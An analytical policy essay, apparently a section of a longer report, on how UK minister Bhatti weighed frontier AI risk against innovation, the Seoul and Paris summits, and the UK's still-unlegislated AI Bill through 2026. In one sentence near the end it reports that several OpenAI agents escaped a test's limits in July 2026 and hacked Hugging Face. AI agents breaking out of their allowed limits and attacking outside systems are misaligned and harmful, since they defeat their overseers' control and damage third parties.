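The ministers' statement includes the examples, but the agreement is weaker than Bhatti made it sound. Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. They did not call the thresholds "shared", a word that comes from the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, on which Bhatti plainly based his passage. But he also said that countries would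 develop "proposals" for discussion, so a careful listener could have inferred that nobody had yet fixed a threshold.

Chris Bryant asked how governments would draw up these thresholds, what legal force they would have in Britain, and whether China had signed the ministers' statement. Bhatti answered none of these questions.

China had not signed, and Bhatti could have said so directly. The government's press release, published the day before, listed the signatories without China and said separately that China had "participated in-person" and "engaged in" the discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) said more bluntly that China attended but was "not part of the agreements".

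When Logan raised China again at the end of the debate, in friendlier terms, Bhatti said it was "really important for China to be in the room" because AI is not confined by borders. The case for inviting China is reasonable, and its signature on the Bletchley Declaration had been one of the summit's more surprising results. But China attended the next summit without signing the ministers' text, and Bhatti did not tell MPs this when he reported on that summit.

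### From Paris to the Manchester Compact

Bhatti had promised that Britain would work with France so that the next summit "continues the legacy" of Bletchley. By the time it met in Paris in February 2025, Labour was in government. The summit produced no shared thresholds. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Britain and the United States both refused to sign the hosts' broad declaration on AI.

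Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, later explained the decision in a letter to another peer. Britain had agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, but felt that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. This was an odd position for the country that had started the summits, because it had presented the Bletchley Declaration as a triumph even though that text was not very practical either.

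Under Labour, a ministerial letter from early 2025, UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*, still cited the 28 signatures and the agreement with the US institute as signs of Britain's "global leadership", much as Bhatti had.

In September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a new international agreement, to be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. He gave details on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

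1. People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of what Burnham asked for was already in the Seoul texts. Ministers there had endorsed human oversight and outside evaluation, companies had promised transparency, and Bhatti had told the Commons that the network would share information about incidents. Burnham would have had less to ask for if those promises had worked as Bhatti described.

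Burnham's urgency is new. He was responding to a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". The institute also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's "line in the sand" is also clearer than Bhatti's, because he specified that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

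The G20 would bring China back into the negotiation, along with Russia, which had no part in the Bletchley Declaration. Its members have already agreed on AI, though in a way that may not help Burnham. In September 2026 all of them, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that they favoured existing regulators over new ones but still had large differences over safety. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the compact.

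Barker (2026) noted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the leaders are not due to meet in Manchester until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. As a first step, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

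## How did he weigh frontier AI risk against innovation, and why did he put off legislation?

None of the promises that companies made at Bletchley or Seoul had the force of law. Bhatti defended that arrangement, though he expected it to end at some point. He never gave his whole argument in one place, but his answers between November 2023 and May 2024 fit together well enough to put it in order:

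1. Ministers should understand the risks of AI before they decide what to do about them.
2. Existing regulators should deal with most uses of AI, each applying the same principles to its own sector.
3. The companies that build the most powerful models should work with the AI Safety Institute voluntarily.
4. The government should bring in binding measures when the time is right, and not before.

He defended the delay most fully at the parliamentary group's meeting on 26 February 2024. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired the group, asked how anyone could "possibly rely on a voluntary system" in which regulators had no real enforcement power. According to APPG AI's edited transcript, Bhatti replied that binding measures would come eventually, but that rushing into them "would risk derailing the progress we've made".

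As evidence, Bhatti said that in his third week in the job he had addressed a meeting that included members of the European Parliament, and that one who had worked on the EU's AI law told him Britain had got it right. He said he "nearly fell off" his chair. He added that DeepMind and Imperial College had also praised the British approach.

These endorsements are weak support for his approach. DeepMind's approval is unsurprising, since it would have been one of the first companies to face any binding rules. The European politician's praise is more interesting, but Bhatti didn't say who it was or which part of the British approach had impressed them. He also didn't say which binding measure would cause the damage he warned about. A duty to tell the government about a large training run would probably cost a company much less than a full licensing system, but he didn't distinguish between them.

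He also did not say how ministers would know when it was time to legislate. He came closest when Markus Anderljung asked him what a future regime might look like. Bhatti warned developers that if they stopped taking part in the voluntary process, "the Government will not stand idly by". Since the institute could not compel anyone, this was in effect a threat to legislate. Such a threat can keep companies in a voluntary scheme if they believe it. Less than two months later, Politico reported that three leading developers had not yet given access to unreleased models. They had not withdrawn from the process, but the warning seemed meant for this sort of case, and no bill followed.

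The argument is also partly circular. The government wanted to understand the most powerful models before it wrote a law, but it could study unreleased models only if companies agreed, and only a law could guarantee that access. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because the institute learned a good deal from public models and its access improved later in 2024. Still, the companies had some control over how soon the government would feel ready to regulate them.

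### How his words on legislation changed

Bhatti kept the option of legislation open without committing to it when he replied to Tracey Crouch on 15 November 2023 that the government was "not saying that there will not be any legislation in the future", as Parallel Parliament records.

By February 2024 he had gone much further. According to the transcript, he said of highly capable systems that "at some point, legislation will be required", and he returned to the point several times.

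On 23 May he told MPs that the government would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right", according to the House of Commons record. This is weaker than what he had said in February, since a government can be willing to legislate without ever needing to. But he presented it as a summary of the policy published that February, so the setting probably explains the difference better than a change of mind does. He had been reassuring specialists who wanted rules in February, whereas now he was arguing with Labour the day after Rishi Sunak had called a general election, when he could no longer promise a bill.

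The government may have been closer to acting than Bhatti let on. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives were working on a law requiring safety assessments of the leading models. Those were only rumours, but they fit his February statements better than his May ones.

### The regulators and the risk register

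In the AI White Paper of March 2023, DSIT set out five principles for regulators to apply. Wiggin lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means people can challenge a decision and get a remedy.

When MPs questioned him about biased AI in December 2023, Bhatti said the risk of bias depends on how people use a system, so regulators should work out what fairness means in their own sectors. This approach suits a tool with one job, such as software that scores loan applications, better than it suits a frontier model. The same company may sell a frontier model to banks, hospitals and police forces at once, and the model's worst risks don't belong to any of those sectors. The government therefore needed a separate, voluntary arrangement for the most powerful models.

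In November 2023, an MP asked DSIT for its evidence that regulators had the powers they needed. In his written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Bhatti pointed to the data protection regulator's guidance on AI, the medicines regulator's plan for AI in medical devices and the competition regulator's report on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on). These showed that regulators were paying attention to AI, but a regulator can publish guidance without having the powers it needs. Bhatti conceded that the government might later extend a regulator's remit or give it new powers.

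Greg Clark had raised the same issue two weeks earlier, asking why the government had not acted on its White Paper's suggestion of a law to empower regulators. Bhatti answered only the part of his question about elections.

The government gave regulators £10 million to improve their ability to deal with AI, but no new powers. It asked them to publish their plans by the end of April 2024, and Bhatti later told MPs they had done so. At the February meeting, Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with companies that could outspend them. In reply, Bhatti talked about standards, bias and training schemes, but not the regulators' budgets.

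DSIT also set up a Central AI Risk Function, the small team of officials that kept the government's register of AI risks. According to Bhatti's written answer of 19 February 2024 on Parallel Parliament, the team assessed risks, monitored those on the register and identified an "owner" in government for each. DSIT would handle the risks that cut across departments.

Two days later, he was asked whether DSIT had a deadline for acting once a risk went on the register, and he gave none. He said in the answer on Parallel Parliament that the right response depended on the risk and that in many cases another department was in charge. The answer is reasonable, because it would be odd to set the same deadline for exam cheating and biological weapons, but it gave MPs no way of telling whether an entry on the register had led to anything.

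More than two years later, coordination was still a weakness. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. The committee was judging Labour's record as well as the Conservatives', and was concerned with people's rights rather than frontier models, but Bhatti's department had created its central function to provide that coordination. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government, in its response that November, again stressed the role of existing regulators.

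### His "personal mission"

At the February meeting, Bhatti used an interview he had given to illustrate his mission to talk about AI's opportunities as much as its risks. He said about 90 per cent of the interview was about the opportunities and 10 per cent about the risks, but all the headlines were about the risks.

Bhatti's mission was less personal than it sounded, because it matched what a House of Lords committee had asked for earlier that month. The committee had criticised the government for focusing too narrowly on safety and had called for a shift towards opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024).

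Bhatti's unscripted answers fit the mission better than his prepared statement of 23 May did. The statement is mostly about risk, but when MPs asked questions he turned to examples such as Brainomix, a company whose software was helping 37 NHS trusts identify strokes early.

In February, while discussing elections, he also said he believed that misinformation and disinformation posed "a greater threat" than the general challenges of more advanced language models. If the transcript is right, he thought a harm already visible in 2024 was more serious than the dangers the Bletchley summit had mainly focused on. This may help explain why he was in no hurry to legislate for frontier models, although he never made that connection himself.

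David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, also thought the debate had become too fixated on AI safety, but he wanted strict requirements on companies to be transparent and accountable. He thought these would leave companies free to innovate on the technical side. Bhatti replied that the government could not put one principle ahead of another.

### Is safety "an enabler of growth"?

Bhatti used this phrase twice on 23 May 2024. If he was right, ministers had much less need to balance safety against innovation, because making AI safer would also help the economy. People and companies hold back from technology they don't trust, good safety work gives them a reason to trust it, and wider use makes the economy more productive.

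The department shared his view. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, Viscount Camrose said that AI had to be safe for people to adopt it, and that he saw no "either/or" between safety and innovation.

Bhatti's evidence for the claim was poor. He told MPs about £2 billion of recent investment, including money from the computing company CoreWeave, and about Scale AI's decision to put a headquarters in Britain, but he gave no sign that safety policy was among the companies' reasons. Aival, a start-up he had visited that checks medical AI, was a better example. Medical AI systems perform differently depending on the make and settings of the scanner, so he thought independent verification was very important. A hospital that can see the results of those checks has a good reason to buy the system.

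At the February meeting, Zoe Webster, who ran the AI team at the telecoms company BT, said companies were keeping AI to internal uses because they feared what might happen if customers dealt with it directly. They had seen the delivery company DPD's chatbot swear and criticise the company, and Air Canada's give a customer answers that didn't match the airline's policy. Suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled to answer even basic questions about their own systems. She said smaller firms would find it even harder than BT to get answers.

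Webster agreed with Bhatti that a lack of reassurance was slowing adoption, and she concluded that the government should make the Bletchley commitments mandatory "sooner rather than later". She also wanted developers to have a duty to report incidents. Bhatti answered that trust would grow as standards developed, and did not take up either proposal.

Her examples were embarrassing chatbots, not models that help make weapons, so they don't show that testing for extreme dangers increases growth. They also point to a problem with the voluntary system, since tests whose results the institute kept confidential could do little to reassure BT.

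Later evidence mostly supports the link between trust and adoption. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites a study in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. It also reports that many police forces had held back from newer biometric technology because they lacked a clear legal framework. This evidence shows only what people say is stopping them. Nobody in these debates measured how much a particular rule would increase use.

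In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same connection in *Guardrails for growth*. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and said Britain would not get the full benefit unless people trusted the technology. Like Webster, the MPs saw this as a reason to legislate. Bhatti's premise has held up, but it has helped the case for binding rules more than the case for waiting.

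### The case for binding rules

Labour MPs pressed Bhatti on AI legislation from his first day at the dispatch box. Preet Kaur Gill said that AI was "already falling into the wrong hands" and that a general election was coming. Matt Rodda accused the government of inconsistency because the Prime Minister had warned that terrorists could use AI to build chemical or biological weapons, yet had not acted to regulate it. Bhatti told Rodda that the response would be "contextual and proportionate", but this answer did not explain why such a serious danger did not call for a law.

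On 10 January 2024 Peter Kyle criticised the government's delays, saying that companies were excited about AI but "deeply frustrated" by uncertainty over regulation. He said the White Paper had come out a year late and ministers had then missed their own target of responding to the consultation in 2023. Bhatti said only that the response would come "in due course", and it appeared four weeks later.

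Kyle's complaint matters because Bhatti treated early legislation as the risk to innovation, but waiting can also slow innovation if companies put off decisions until they know the rules. Bhatti could have replied to Kyle that a hasty law, soon amended, would create even more uncertainty, but he didn't.

A voluntary scheme in his own department had also just failed. The Intellectual Property Office had brought together technology companies and the creative industries to write a code on AI and copyright, but Bhatti acknowledged at the February meeting that they had not reached agreement. Agreement is harder to reach on copyright than on safety testing in one respect, because the two sides wanted opposite things, but the failure showed what can happen when a company has no legal reason to settle.

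The argument came to a head on 23 May 2024. Chris Bryant pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, whose report Bhatti had just praised, thought more regulation was obviously necessary. Bryant then listed what Labour would require of the most powerful AI companies:

- They would report to the government before training models above a certain level of capability.
- They would carry out safety testing and evaluation.
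- They would maintain strong information security.

Bhatti replied that Labour "keep talking about legislating but cannot tell us what they would legislate for". Bryant answered that they had just told him, and that he should have listened.

Bryant was right, and Bhatti partly conceded it by complaining instead about a lack of "robust detail". This second objection was fairer, because Bryant hadn't said where the capability threshold would be, who would enforce the duties or what the penalties would be. But Bhatti had spent six months declining to say what his own government's eventual law would contain.

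### What happened to Labour's AI Bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. In September it defended the plan in terms close to Bhatti's, saying in an answer on Parallel Parliament that binding requirements would support growth by giving developers clarity and "boosting public trust and business confidence".

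Bhatti was now a shadow minister. On 8 October 2024 he asked when the government would consult on "the potential merits" of an AI Bill, as Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Bhatti* shows. The wording suggests that he was still unconvinced a bill was necessary, but it was a good question for someone who had accused Labour of having no plan. (On the same day he asked about preparations for the next AI summit and put it in November 2024, though he had told MPs in May that it would be in early 2025.)

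Feryal Clark told him on 14 October that Labour would legislate, strengthen the institute's role and launch a full consultation "shortly" (Parallel Parliament). Hersey (2024) wrote in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says* that Clark appeared to be retreating from an earlier promise to establish the institute in law. But in another answer on 14 October, Clark said the government still intended to do so (Parallel Parliament).

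The retreat came later. In July 2025 Clark said the consultation would appear "later this year", according to Parallel Parliament. Three days afterwards, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. In her answer, published by UK Parliament, Clark did not mention the institute and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. That October, when a peer asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer, also published by UK Parliament.

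Labour ministers had also begun to sound like Bhatti on timing. One told peers in July 2025 that "if we rush the consultation, we will get this wrong", according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. He added that the EU seemed to want changes to its own AI law. That is better evidence for Bhatti's caution than any Bhatti had offered. By November a minister could not confirm when a bill would come, according to the record of a later Lords exchange, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

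Pressure to legislate grew in 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

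At that year's Labour Party conference he was more dismissive, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, told her this overstated the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does not require a model to be safe.

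*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. Bryant's requirement for safety testing would have partly filled another gap, the absence of safety evidence before release.

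As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced its promised bill, and the institute still had no statutory footing. Business Quarter reported that the government had no timetable for legislation. Bhatti had wanted to understand the risks before legislating. Andy Burnham says the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office, but when MPs asked about an AI Bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. For now he is asking companies to cooperate. He told MPs on 30 November that the independent experts in his planned compact might work inside the AI companies, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).
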